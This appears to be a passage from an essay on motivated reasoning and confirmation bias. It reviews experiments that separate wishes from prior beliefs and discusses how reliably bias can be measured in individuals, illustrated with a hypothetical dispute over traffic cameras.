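Five years after defending the word "bias" against Baron and Jost, Peter Ditto took a different position in the *Annual Review of Psychology*. In their review of the field, *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024) conclude that people do favour information that suits their side, and that both wishes and ordinary thinking contribute to this. They recommend that researchers study what predicts this bias and how it works, rather than try to decide whether it is irrational. They propose judging political reasoning by its practical effects on people's lives and on democratic government.

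This advice is sensible for a psychologist who wants to know when partisan bias is strong, but it is less useful to Ben, who wants to know whether Ana has treated the county's study fairly.

Research on both older questions has continued. *Partisan or Principled?* (2025) reports two experiments with 2,352 participants, in which Democrats and Republicans were both more tolerant of violations of democratic norms that helped their own party, though not always equally, even when the stakes looked identical. The social psychologist Tyler Hubeny asked whether supporters of different parties believe different things because they follow different media or because they are motivated to. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* reports that the study found the facts people have been exposed to are only part of the explanation. The rest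 need not all be motivation, since two people who have read the same reports may still trust them to different degrees.

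## Which experiments can separate a motive from a prior belief?

An experimenter can separate a motive from a prior belief by controlling the evidence, so that everyone knows how far it should change a person's belief, or by varying the motive among people who have seen the same evidence. With either method, motivated reasoning is hardest to detect in someone like Carla, whose motive had already raised her confidence in cameras from 50% to 90% before the experiment.

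### Signals whose reliability everyone knows

If people know that a source is right 70% of the time, they can calculate how much its report should count. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand used this in their test with "TRUE" and "FALSE" labels. Political scientist Seth Hill's earlier paper, *Learning Together Slowly* (2017), used a similar task to study how people learn political facts. Little and Nunnari report that people in such experiments generally update in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but by the wrong amount. They also count Hill's study among those in which people responded differently to good and bad news.

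The errors everyone makes in these tasks can hide the effect of a wish. Suppose people start at 50% and hear from a source that is right 70% of the time. They should go up to 70% after good news and down to 30% after bad news. If they go to 62% and 41% instead, they fall 8 points short after good news and 11 points short after bad news. Most of the shortfall is ordinary conservatism, the tendency to update too little on any news, and only the 3-point difference might come from a wish. Detecting a difference that small takes a large experiment.

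*The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), by the economists David Eil and Justin Rao, tested whether people respond differently to good and bad news about their own intelligence and attractiveness. They responded more to good news. Later experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Thaler lists three experiments, including Eil and Rao's, that found a stronger response to good news, and five that did not.

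*Belief updating* (Barron, 2020) tested a purely financial motive. Participants were told the chance that each of two possibilities was true, then received a series of signals of known reliability. Some earned the same whichever possibility was true, while others earned a larger bonus if a particular one was. Those with a bonus at stake did not respond more to good news than to bad news, and on average both groups came close to Bayes' rule. Barron also looked for a sizeable minority who favoured good news and found none.

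Paying people for both the outcome and the accuracy of their estimates can distort the estimates they report. Someone who will get a bonus if one possibility is true can insure herself by reporting a lower probability for it than she believes, because she then earns more for accuracy if the bonus doesn't come. This could conceal wishful thinking. Barron measured this tendency in a separate task and corrected for it, which makes his null result more convincing. But the result may not extend to beliefs about intelligence or good looks, which people want much more than a laboratory bonus.

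### A message that should teach nothing

Thaler avoided the problem of general errors by giving people messages they could learn nothing from. In one question he told them that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. He assumed that Republicans would like the answer to be high and Democrats would like it to be low. People gave their median, the number they thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below. A message then told them that the answer was above or below their median. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and people estimated how likely it was that it came from True News.

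Suppose a Republican guesses 50, meaning she thinks there is a 50% chance that the real figure is higher. True News sends "greater" if it is higher, and Fake News sends "greater" if it is lower, so she should think each source had a 50% chance of sending that message. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1. The same is true of "less", so neither message should change her view of the source. Ana's trust in the county's study fell because she had expected a different result, whereas Thaler's participants did not expect one message more than the other. A person who underweights all evidence or overweights her prior would still treat the two messages alike.

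In Thaler's analysis, the 897 Americans who preferred one party to the other thought that messages favouring their own party's view were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics, which included climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination. Compared with messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, participants thought that messages favouring their party's view were about 4 points more likely to be true and messages against it about 5 points less likely. Thaler's estimates imply a gap of about 14 points for someone who gives one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest. He repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

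The result depends on people's guesses being their real medians. If the Republican who guessed 50 actually thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the figure is higher, she should put the chance that "greater" came from True News at 54.5%, and the chance that "less" did at 45.5%. That is a gap of 9 points with no motivated reasoning. Such small errors are easy to make, but they would explain Thaler's result only if people's guesses erred against their own party's view on topic after topic. Thaler suggests this could happen if people guess hastily, then move towards what they really believe when the message makes them think again. But they spent about as long on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds). People might also have answered in support of their party without believing their answers, but Thaler argues that they would then have had no reason to shift their guesses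 further in its favour after the message, as they did.

Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, used the same method to test which kinds of wishes matter. The questions covered topics on which nearly everyone would prefer the same answer, including the survival rate of children with leukaemia, infant mortality and deaths in armed conflicts. The more than 1,500 participants trusted good news 0.2 points less than bad news, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the same research, people trusted messages that suited their party 5.3 points more, and messages that they had done better than expected on the test 8.5 points more. Most people care whether children survive leukaemia, so wanting something to be true is apparently not enough to bias how people judge such messages.

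The null results for pleasant facts and for money support the view that a preference biases reasoning only if it involves a person's sense of who they are. On that view, Ana's old campaign is a better reason to suspect motivated reasoning than Ben's speeding fines are.

Carla would still pass Thaler's test. In the earlier example, her wish led her to say that cameras cut crashes by 20%, when her evidence suggested 10%. If she now thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 20%, she'll trust the messages "greater" and "less" equally. The test detects a wish only if the wish affects how she treats the new message.

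### Wanting one winner and expecting another

In politics, people usually expect the outcome they want, or at least believe what their side wants to be true, so evidence they welcome also tends to confirm what they already believe. The 2016 American presidential election was an exception, because many people who wanted Donald Trump to win expected Hillary Clinton to win. For them, a poll showing Clinton ahead was unwelcome but confirmed their expectation.

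Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, recruited 900 Americans before the 2016 presidential election and analysed 811. About half expected their preferred candidate to win. The other 405 expected their candidate to lose, and 314 of them supported Trump. Everyone read a short passage about national polls, with a chart, suggesting that either Clinton or Trump would win, and gave their expectations before and after reading it.

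People moved further towards the polls when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not they had expected that candidate to win. They also moved further when the polls contradicted their expectation, which is the opposite of confirmation bias. Tappin and colleagues suspected this was because many people had started out too certain to become any surer. Among the 370 people who were less confident at the start, it made little difference whether the polls matched their expectations, but it still mattered whether the polls matched their wishes. The median shift towards the polls was 3.1 points when the news was welcome and 0.7 when it wasn't.

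Bayes' rule partly explains why contrary polls moved people further. Someone who is 80% sure that Clinton will win has odds of 4 to 1. A poll in Clinton's favor with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises those odds to 8 to 1, or 89%, a gain of 9 points. An equally strong poll against Clinton lowers them to 2 to 1, or 67%, a loss of 13 points. We should therefore expect reasonable people to show little sign of confirmation bias, as this study found.

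The effect of wishes is harder to explain away, but Tappin and colleagues could not randomly assign which candidate their participants wanted to win. Trump's supporters may have differed from Clinton's in other ways, such as believing that polls understated his support. Someone who believes that would treat a poll with Trump ahead as stronger evidence than a poll with Clinton ahead, even if she didn't care who won. Her belief about polls would play the same role as Dan's belief about the evaluators' honesty.

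It can also be hard to tell what someone wants. Tappin and colleagues discuss a study in which people who firmly believed in man-made climate change responded more to news that warming would be faster than expected. This could be confirmation bias overcoming a wish for less warming, but activists may also want to be proved right. The 2016 election made a better test because people who predicted their own candidate's defeat are unlikely to have wanted that prediction to come true.

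### Judging a study before seeing its result

If Ana rates the methods of the county's study before she learns what it found, neither her wish nor her prior belief can affect the rating. Any change in her rating after she learns the result is due to the result. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022), a dissertation supervised by Peter Ditto, applied this idea to people's judgements of research. As the title indicates, keeping the result from evaluators made partisan bias easier to see and reduced it.

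Blinding by itself does not separate a motive from a prior belief. Ana's prior alone would lower her trust in the study from 70% to 32% when she learned the result. Celniker therefore measured separately how much a person supported a policy and how effective she believed it to be, and compared both with the study ratings. If two people are equally sure that cameras work, but the one who supports them more marks the unwelcome study down further, that points to a motive.

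The comparison depends on how precisely people report their beliefs. Suppose they can only say that cameras "probably" work. Some mean 65% and others mean 95%, and those who mean 95% are likely to be keener on cameras. Keenness would then predict how harshly people judged the study, even if only their confidence affected their judgment. Coarser questions about belief make it easier to mistake the effect of a prior for the effect of a motive.

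People can also say in advance how a fact would affect their opinions. In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) surveyed 2,000 Americans on nine issues, and each person answered on five. On climate change, people first guessed how many of the last 20 years were among the hottest on record according to NASA. The answer was 19. One group then gave their opinions without learning the answer, a second group gave theirs after learning it, and a third said what their opinions would be if the figure were 19, without knowing that it was.

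People who only imagined learning a fact said their opinions would differ clearly from those of people with no information, but people who actually learned it had nearly the same opinions as people with no information. Most of this gap between predicted and actual opinions came from facts that did not suit a person's politics. Lilley and Wheaton conclude that people think they are open to evidence but fail to act on it when they get it.

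With this method, nobody has to know the correct likelihood ratio, because people set the standard themselves. Distrust of NASA can't easily explain the gap either, since both the guess and the fact were about what NASA reports. But the gap may measure how badly people predict their own responses. The third group considered three possible figures in turn, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers, while the people who learned the truth saw only one. Lilley and Wheaton also counted a fact as unfavourable when the person's side had guessed further from it than the other side had. Unfavourable facts were therefore also more surprising, and it can be reasonable to find a surprising fact harder to accept.

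The third group later learned the real figures too. They mostly did what they had said they would do on the opinion they had been asked about in advance, but hardly did so on a closely related one, such as whether the government should act on climate change when the earlier question was whether it is happening. A week later, they had also partly gone back on the first opinion. If they had only overestimated how much facts matter to them, it is odd that they followed through on one question but not the other. However, a wish to look consistent could explain why they followed through on the first, so this part of the study is better evidence about commitment than about wishes.

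### Giving people a side they did not choose

Random assignment deals with the objection that people with different wishes also know different things. In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) used a fake personality test to assign people at random to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged whether statements were true or false, such as that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Because the teams were random, members of Team Spain knew no more about Spain on average than members of Team Greece.

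To analyse the answers, Hubeny and colleagues used signal detection theory, which distinguishes two reasons why someone might accept a false statement. She may be unable to tell true statements from false ones, or she may accept statements too readily whether they are true or not. Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, give the formulas. H is the share of true statements that a person calls true, and FA, for false alarms, is the share of false statements that she calls true. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5 and 31% becomes −0.5. Then:

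truth sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

acceptance threshold: c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

An invented member of Team Spain might answer like this:

| Statements | True ones she accepts | False ones she accepts | Truth sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour Spain | 77% | 40% | 1 | −0.25 |
| Favour Greece | 60% | 23% | 1 | 0.25 |

She tells true from false equally well whether or not a statement favours Spain, but she needs less convincing when it does. If she knew more about Spain, she would accept more of the true statements about it and fewer of the false ones, so her truth sensitivity would be higher.

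Either a wish or a prior belief can lower someone's threshold for accepting a claim as true. Someone with a truth sensitivity of 1 who thinks that 56% of the statements favouring Spain are true will judge those statements most accurately with a threshold of about −0.25. In four experiments with 2,423 people, Gawronski and colleagues found a strong tendency to use lower thresholds for political claims that favoured people's own side. This tendency was unrelated to how well people told true claims from false ones. But supporters of a party may have learned to expect more of the claims favouring it to be true, so their thresholds could reflect their priors.

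Hubeny and colleagues could rule out prior beliefs as the explanation because a personality test with random results gives nobody a reason to expect better facts about Spain. Across two experiments with 1,411 people, participants still had lower thresholds for statements that favoured their own team. This is one of the clearest results on the subject because the two teams differed only in which side they were on.

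Still, a participant who has no idea which country has more Nobel Prizes may choose the answer that favours her team to support it, without believing the answer. The Association for Psychological Science quotes Hubeny as saying that people were "more accepting" of information that favoured their team, but they may have accepted it in a quiz without being convinced. The effect may also be different for a party that someone has supported for thirty years. That loyalty is probably stronger than loyalty to a team assigned by a personality test, but people also have more real knowledge that could counter it.

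### Having to argue a side

Little and Nunnari ran two experiments to test whether people reach different beliefs when they learn of a motive before the evidence rather than after it.

In the first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot propositions from American states, including one that would have introduced ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Politicians from both parties had supported and opposed each proposition, so Little and Nunnari could truthfully list Democrats for it and Republicans against it, or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the proposition. Half of the time they saw the list of politicians first, and otherwise they saw the argument first.

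People were about 12 points more likely to say they would vote for a proposition when their own party supported it than when the other party did. An argument in favour rather than against raised support by only about 5.5 points. People also thought better of arguments that agreed with their party. These results don't prove that people wanted their party to be right, since an endorsement is evidence for anyone who trusts the party. If that wish had affected how they read the arguments, an endorsement should have had a larger effect when it came before the arguments. Its effect was about 0.8 points smaller, and the margin of error allowed for an increase of at most about one point.

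The second experiment randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against each of three propositions, with a bonus if theirs was more persuasive than a rival's. Some learned their side before reading four short pieces of information, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people arguing for a proposition ended up about 7 points more likely to vote for it than people arguing against it. Among those who learned it before reading, the gap was nearly 12 points.

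A randomly chosen side is no evidence about whether a proposition is any good, so it can't by itself justify either gap. But writing an argument makes a person think of reasons that would not otherwise have occurred to her. She can reasonably take them into account, although she should also remember that she looked only on one side, as Ana should when she checks only the unfavourable studies. This could explain the 7 points, but not the extra 5, because everyone wrote an argument and saw the same sort of information.

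About half of the extra 5 points appeared while people were reading, as the beliefs of those who knew they would argue in favour and those who knew they would argue against diverged. People were also more likely to use helpful information in their argument if they had known when reading it that it would help. Little and Nunnari had not planned these analyses, so they call the evidence suggestive. They found no clear difference in what people remembered. Another part of the gap may come from people who learned their side early shifting towards it twice, once when they learned it and again when they wrote the argument.

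Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. Little and Nunnari cite research at international debating competitions, where speakers' views moved towards the positions they had been randomly assigned. They also cite a 2025 study by Yunhao Zhang and David Rand in which paying people to attend to one side's information had about the same effect as making them argue that side. That result makes it less certain that debaters want to believe their own case. They may instead be persuaded by the material they find while preparing to argue it. By the definition used here, this is only borderline motivated reasoning, because the motive is to win an argument and the belief is a by-product.

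The null result for party endorsements is also limited, because Little and Nunnari needed propositions that were politically neutral enough for either party to endorse, and so could not test abortion or immigration. They suggest that activists and politicians, who argue for a living, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. This is a guess, but it would apply to Ana, who once campaigned for cameras.

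### Evidence with two explanations

Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, gave 193 students at Purdue University evidence that they could explain in two ways. Each round had two carts, and each cart held an urn labelled X and an urn labelled Y. A coin toss determined the cart, and a die determined the label. The students saw one ball from the selected urn and said how likely the urn was to be an X.

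In one version of the task, the urns held these shares of purple balls:

| | Urn X | Urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% |

Suppose X and Y are equally likely and the ball is purple. If it came from cart A, the chance of X is 0.70/0.95, or 74%. If it came from cart B, the chance is 0.35/1.20, or 29%. Taking both carts into account, as Bayes' rule requires, gives 49%. But a student might instead consider only the cart that better explains a purple ball, which is cart B because it holds more of them, and answer 29%. If she wants the answer to be X, a modest bias is enough to make her prefer cart A, which raises her answer to 74%.

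In half of the rounds the students earned the same whichever urn it was, and Qiao used their answers in those rounds to sort them into types. More than 60% of the students took both carts into account, about 17% picked the better explanation, and the rest hardly changed their starting estimates. In the other half the students earned five times as much if the urn was an X. This raised their estimates of X by 1.7 points overall, by 8.4 points among students who picked one explanation, and by only 0.5 points among students who considered both.

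The overall effect is small, as one would expect after Barron's null result. Evidence in real disputes usually has more than one explanation. Crashes in the county, for example, may have stayed the same because cameras are useless or because the speed limit went up. Qiao's account of the effect is that a wish can make someone who settles on a single explanation switch to the other, while barely affecting someone who keeps both in mind. The evidence for this is still thin, since 17% of 193 is only about 33 students, and a different statistical model put a third of the students in that group, though the difference between the groups remained.

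### What the experiments show together

| Design | What it controls | Main result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals of known reliability (Hill, Eil and Rao, Barron) | How far people should move | Good news about oneself counted for more in some studies; money made no difference | General errors can hide a wish |
| Message about one's own median (Thaler, Thaler) | Likelihood ratio of 1 | Trust 5 to 9 points higher for welcome political news, no higher for merely pleasant news | Inaccurate medians |
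| Desire crossed with expectation (Tappin and colleagues) | Whether news is confirming | Median shift of 3.1 points for welcome polls, 0.7 for unwelcome | The two camps may trust polls differently |
| Rating methods blind (Celniker) | Knowledge of the result | Blinding reduced partisan bias | Rough measures of the prior |
| Imagined and real facts (Lilley and Wheaton) | The fact itself | People changed their opinions only when imagining | People may predict themselves badly |
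| Random team (Hubeny and colleagues) | Prior knowledge | Lower threshold for statements favouring one's team | Playing along |
| Order of information (Little and Nunnari) | Total information | No effect for party endorsements; about 5 extra points when arguing | Attention without any wish to believe |
| Two explanations (Qiao) | Priors and evidence | 1.7 points overall, 8.4 for people who pick one explanation | Few people of that type |

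Each of these results can be explained without motivated reasoning, but each needs a different explanation. Inaccurate medians can't explain why assigning people to a random team changes what they accept, and playing along for a team can't explain why learning one's side early matters more than learning it late. All of these separate explanations would have to be true for wishes to have no effect, so I think it's reasonable to conclude that wishes affect belief.

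Motives involving money or pleasant facts had little or no effect in these experiments, while those involving people's own abilities, their politics or the side they had to argue usually had some. However, party endorsement did not change how people read arguments in Little and Nunnari's first experiment, although Thaler found a clear effect of party on trust. The parties had long taken sides on Thaler's topics, such as gun laws and climate change, but not on Little and Nunnari's propositions. A party's endorsement of an unfamiliar proposal may give people very little to defend. If so, it is surprising that Hubeny's participants were affected by belonging to a team assigned through a fake personality test. Nobody has yet run an experiment that would settle this.

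The effects are modest. A wish would produce Thaler's 9-point gap if it worked like an extra piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A wish of that strength would make Ana 66% sure that cameras work after the county's study, when she should be 61% sure. Ben could hardly notice a 5-point difference, but if she says she is 88% sure, a wish of ordinary strength doesn't explain her confidence.

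A small bias matters more if it affects every judgement. If it adds an extra factor of 1.2 to each of twelve pieces of news, it multiplies a person's odds by about 9, as Carla's wish did to hers. She could have reached 90% through a dozen misjudgements, each too small for Ben to object to. An experimenter who met her afterwards would take the 90% as her prior.

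## How well can confirmation bias be measured in one person?

Ben has accused one person, but the experiments so far mostly compare groups. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, warns that readers may wrongly infer from group results that everyone is biased to the same degree. If Ana agreed to take a test, a psychologist might be able to tell Ben how prone to confirmation bias she is. But the term covers bias in how people test guesses, choose what to read, weigh arguments and remember facts, and a test of one may not predict much about the others.

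### Testing a guess

In an experiment, Peter Wason told people that the triplet 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule they had to discover. Many guessed "increasing even numbers", proposed triplets such as 8, 10, 12, and heard each time that these fitted. The real rule was simply increasing numbers. The website Shortcogs points out that proposing 7, 8, 9 would have shown them their mistake.

The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that checking cases where one expects a "yes" is often the best way to find an error, so proposing only triplets that fit one's guess need not be a way of avoiding bad news. Suppose Ana tries to list the ten most dangerous of the county's hundred junctions and gets six right. If she inspects a junction on her list, she has a 4 in 10 chance of finding a mistake. If she inspects one of the other 90, her chance is only 4 in 90, because they include just four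 of the ten most dangerous. Checking her own list is the better test whenever it is as long as the true list and covers less than half of the junctions.

The strategy fails in Wason's task because every triplet that fits the guess also fits his much broader rule, so a "yes" can never reveal the error. Someone who doesn't know the rule can't tell that this is the case.

This makes the task hard to use as a test of a person. Berthet and two colleagues adapted it for that purpose, as the web page *confirmation bias 2 4 6 task* describes. In each of three puzzles, people say whether they would try a sequence that fits a given guess and whether they would try one that doesn't. Anyone who chooses only the fitting sequence in all three gets the highest possible bias score, although Klayman and Ha would recommend that strategy in many situations.

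### Choosing what to read

In experiments on **selective exposure**, people typically state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read about it from a list of articles, half on each side. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants and found that, on average, people preferred articles supporting their view by 0.36 standard deviations. According to *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, this equals choosing 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one, so about a third of what people choose goes against their view.

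Scores differed widely between groups. One group of smokers scored 3.32, while a group that had just received support for its view scored −1.50, meaning that its members preferred the other side's information. People also tended to choose opposing information when it would help them with a task, such as preparing for a debate.

What Ana reads is therefore a poor guide to how open-minded she is. If she studies a motorists' newsletter every week, she may be curious, or she may be looking for arguments to rebut. Hutmacher and colleagues cite research in which prejudiced people paid close attention to information that contradicted a stereotype in order to explain it away. If she sees only favourable news, her friends in the road-safety group may be sending it to her. Hart and colleagues describe a 1965 review that found that people mostly come across information that agrees with their views in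 everyday life, but don't consistently prefer it when they can choose freely in laboratory experiments.

A source that leans towards your view can even be more useful than a neutral one. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that cameras work, and will keep supporting them unless her confidence falls below 50%. A neutral newspaper is right 70% of the time, so an unfavourable report would lower her confidence only to 79%. A road-safety magazine prints a favourable report 95% of the time if cameras work and 50% of the time if they don't. An unfavourable report in the magazine would have a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and lower her confidence to 47%, so only the magazine could change what she does. The magazine is useful to her only if she takes its unfavourable reports seriously. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, reach a related conclusion with a model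 that uses mathematics from quantum theory. In their model, the surer people are of a view, the further the best source leans towards it.

### Weighing one's own side

**Myside bias** is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in a way that favours one's own position. The web page *Myside bias* describes a test in which people say whether abortion should be legal and then grade four paragraphs about it. Two argue both sides and two argue only one. The score is a difference between grades, and depends on which side the person is on.

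Stanovich and fellow psychologists Richard West and Maggie Toplak have used several tasks of this kind. In one, Americans were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than a dangerous American car from German roads, and those with higher scores on a college admissions test were no less one-sided. Their 2013 review, *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, concludes that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence. *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from the same research group for the British Psychological Society, makes this claim about university samples. Students probably differ less in ability than the general public, which would make any link between ability and bias harder to detect.

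Researchers have also looked for personality traits that go with myside bias, with conflicting results. In Dolan's study of 975 people (*Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias*, 2022), those readier to admit that they might be wrong gave more similar ratings to Democratic and Republican candidates who had changed their positions. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) measured 15 traits and thinking styles, including intellectual humility, and found that none had a robust link with myside bias across judgements of political claims and claims about COVID-19 vaccines. *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking* (Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson, 2025) found in three studies that people with more intellectual humility and similar virtues showed stronger myside bias, though they also judged arguments for their own side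 more accurately. So Ben can't conclude much about Ana's bias from her being clever or modest.

### Remembering

The evidence that people remember selectively is weaker. Hutmacher and colleagues report that a 1999 meta-analysis found better memory for information that agrees with a person's views, but the effect was small and varied considerably between studies. More recent work suggests that selective memory often doesn't play a large role. One reason may be that someone defending a view can benefit from forgetting an awkward fact, but also from remembering it and preparing an answer. Ana may remember the county's study in detail because she has spent so long looking for flaws in it.

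### Why bias scores are noisy

Ranking people by any of these behaviours requires a reliable score. **Reliability** is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance, such as a lapse of attention or an unlucky choice of questions. It normally ranges from 0 to 1. Researchers often estimate it by checking whether people who score high on one half of the questions also score high on the other half.

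Bias scores are especially prone to noise because most of them are the difference between two ratings. Suppose people grade one essay for cameras and one against. Each grade has a reliability of 0.8, and the two grades correlate at 0.7, mainly because some people mark more generously than others. If each grade has a variance of 1, then 0.8 of it comes from real differences between people and 0.2 from chance.

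Subtracting one grade from the other removes most of what they have in common, including how generous the marker is. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. The chance parts don't cancel, because they have nothing to do with each other, so they add up to 0.4. Only 0.2 of the 0.6 is left for real differences in bias:

reliability of the difference = (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7) = 0.33

Suppose people on average rate their own side's essay 10 points higher than the other side's, with a standard deviation of 10, and Ana rates hers 25 points higher. Part of any extreme score is probably luck, so a psychologist should adjust it towards the average. If the test's reliability is 0.33, the best estimate of Ana's real bias is 10 + 0.33 × 15 ≈ 15 points.

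| Reliability of the test | Best estimate of Ana's bias | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 15 points | 6 to 24 |
| 0.65 | 20 points | 10 to 29 |
| 0.90 | 24 points | 18 to 29 |

Ana scored one and a half standard deviations above average on the least reliable test, but she could easily be less biased than the average person. Adding questions makes the test more reliable because chance errors tend to cancel out. But to raise the reliability from 0.33 to 0.9, the psychologist would need a test 18 times as long, with new questions as good as the old ones.

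### How reliable are the existing tests?

In a 2021 review, Berthet found no reliable test of confirmation bias based on people's performance instead of their self-reports. He then tried his own. He gave 102 students a hypothesis about a job candidate, such as that she was extroverted, and asked them to choose eight interview questions from a list of 20. Eight of the questions assumed the hypothesis was true, eight assumed it was false and four were neutral. The bias score was the percentage of a student's chosen questions that assumed the hypothesis was true.

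The test had a reliability of 0.68, which is good for a test with only four hypotheses. The average score was 52%, but random choices would average 40%, so the typical student was only mildly one-sided. The students' choices may also have depended on which questions seemed most informative.

A test can show a strong bias in a group and still be almost useless for comparing its members. In the same study, Berthet measured the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to carry on with something because of what one has already put into it, such as finishing a dessert when no longer hungry. The students clearly showed this tendency on average, but the reliability of their individual scores was 0.08. The average can be large while the ranking is mostly chance if most people have a bias to a similar degree, or if each question brings it out in different people. A test can also rank people consistently on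 something other than bias.

Teovanović and Berthet, in *On a generality of confirmation bias*, gave 200 people nine tests of how they search for, weigh and remember information. Across the tests, people chose confirming options 69% of the time and disconfirming ones 48% of the time. Reliabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.93, so some of the tests were reliable enough to compare individuals. But scores on different tests had an average correlation of only 0.22. Noise explains part of this low correlation, but correcting for the average reliability of about 0.72 raises it only to about 0.3. Somebody who looks for confirming information may therefore weigh it quite fairly.

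Teovanović and Berthet concluded that the three kinds of confirmation bias are related but largely separate. Using the same design and the same number of people, Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle (2024) concluded in *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias* that the tests share a common factor "at least to some extent". The two conclusions differ mainly in emphasis, and neither would justify judging how biased a person is in general from one short test.

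Longer tests can make a bias easier to measure in one person, as research on the truth effect shows. This is people's tendency to find a statement more believable after seeing it repeatedly. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, found that people's scores were very unstable from one test to the next, probably because the usual measures are unreliable. De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected 108,600 judgements from 543 people, or 200 each, over five sessions. They found differences between people that lasted throughout the 33 days of each experiment. Confirmation bias might also prove a more stable trait than it now seems if researchers tested people at that length.

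### Does bias on one topic predict bias on another?

*Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (Stolp, Finn and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of political bias for individuals. Germans judged 20 statements as true or false, ten about climate and energy and ten about migration and crime. The correct answer suited the left for half of the statements and the right for the other half. The score compares a person's accuracy on the two halves. If someone answers correctly 80% of the time when the correct answer suits the right and 60% of the time when it suits the left, converting these percentages to z-scores, as in signal detection theory, gives 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, a lean to the right.

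This score had a reliability of 0.65. In both studies, with 446 and 1,359 people, scores on the two topics correlated at 0.35, so people who leaned right on climate tended to lean right on migration as well. The scores were more consistent across topics than they look, because even two halves of the test that each mixed both topics correlated at only 0.49.

Ben would be more interested in how strong people's bias is, regardless of its direction, and the correlation between the topics on that measure was only 0.10. If somebody's bias about migration is two standard deviations stronger than average, the best guess is that her bias about climate is only 0.2 standard deviations stronger. Noise probably makes the measured correlation lower than the true one, but a psychologist who had tested Ana on migration would still know almost nothing about how biased she is about cameras. The strength of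 the bias also had little to do with political knowledge (a correlation of 0.15) and nothing to do with education (0.01). These results come from a much broader sample than a university's, and they support the conclusion Stanovich and his colleagues reached about intelligence.

It is also unclear whether the score measures bias. Stolp and colleagues showed people no new evidence, so the answers depended on what people already knew or assumed. A person who reads mostly about crimes by immigrants may make mistakes that favor the right without misjudging anything she read. Party, political values, age and sex together accounted for 47% of the variation in scores, so the test may largely measure where people stand politically. Stolp and colleagues accept that it can't show which mental process produces the errors.

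Tasks with more in common may give more consistent results. In the 2026 study *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, people learned to different degrees from experiences that fitted a cue and those that didn't. The size of this difference was moderately stable between a pain task and a mental effort task. Both tasks are very different from a dispute over road safety, though.

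### What a test could tell Ben about Ana

Ben's best evidence would come from a long test about cameras themselves. A psychologist could ask Ana to grade many invented studies with equally good methods but different results. If she consistently gave higher marks to the studies with favourable results, and by a wider margin than most people do, the psychologist could say with some confidence that results affect her judgement of methods more than they affect most people's. But she might notice the purpose of the test after the first few studies and grade more carefully, so her score would understate how much results sway her at home.

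Even a perfectly reliable score would not prove Ben's accusation, because Ana, reasoning from her prior, would give the same marks as Carla, reasoning from her wish. Repeating the test would make the score more precise but would not show whether a prior or a wish produced it. A high score should make Ben more suspicious of Ana's objections to the county's study, but he would still have to check each one.

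## Do people change their minds when shown good evidence?

When Ben says that Ana ignores evidence, he may mean only that nothing he showed her would change her mind. People often say this about their opponents, and it is easier to check than whether a wish lies behind her 90%. An experimenter only has to give people good evidence against what they believe and see whether their beliefs change.

### The backfire effect

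For some years, many people thought that research supported an even gloomier view, that evidence against a political belief can strengthen it. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this in 2010 and called it the **backfire effect**. They gave undergraduates mock news articles in which a politician made a doubtful claim, some with a correction. The best-known article, which *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes, quoted President George W. Bush implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when American forces invaded in 2003. The correction cited an official report that it had none. Conservatives who read the correction agreed more strongly that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who did not.

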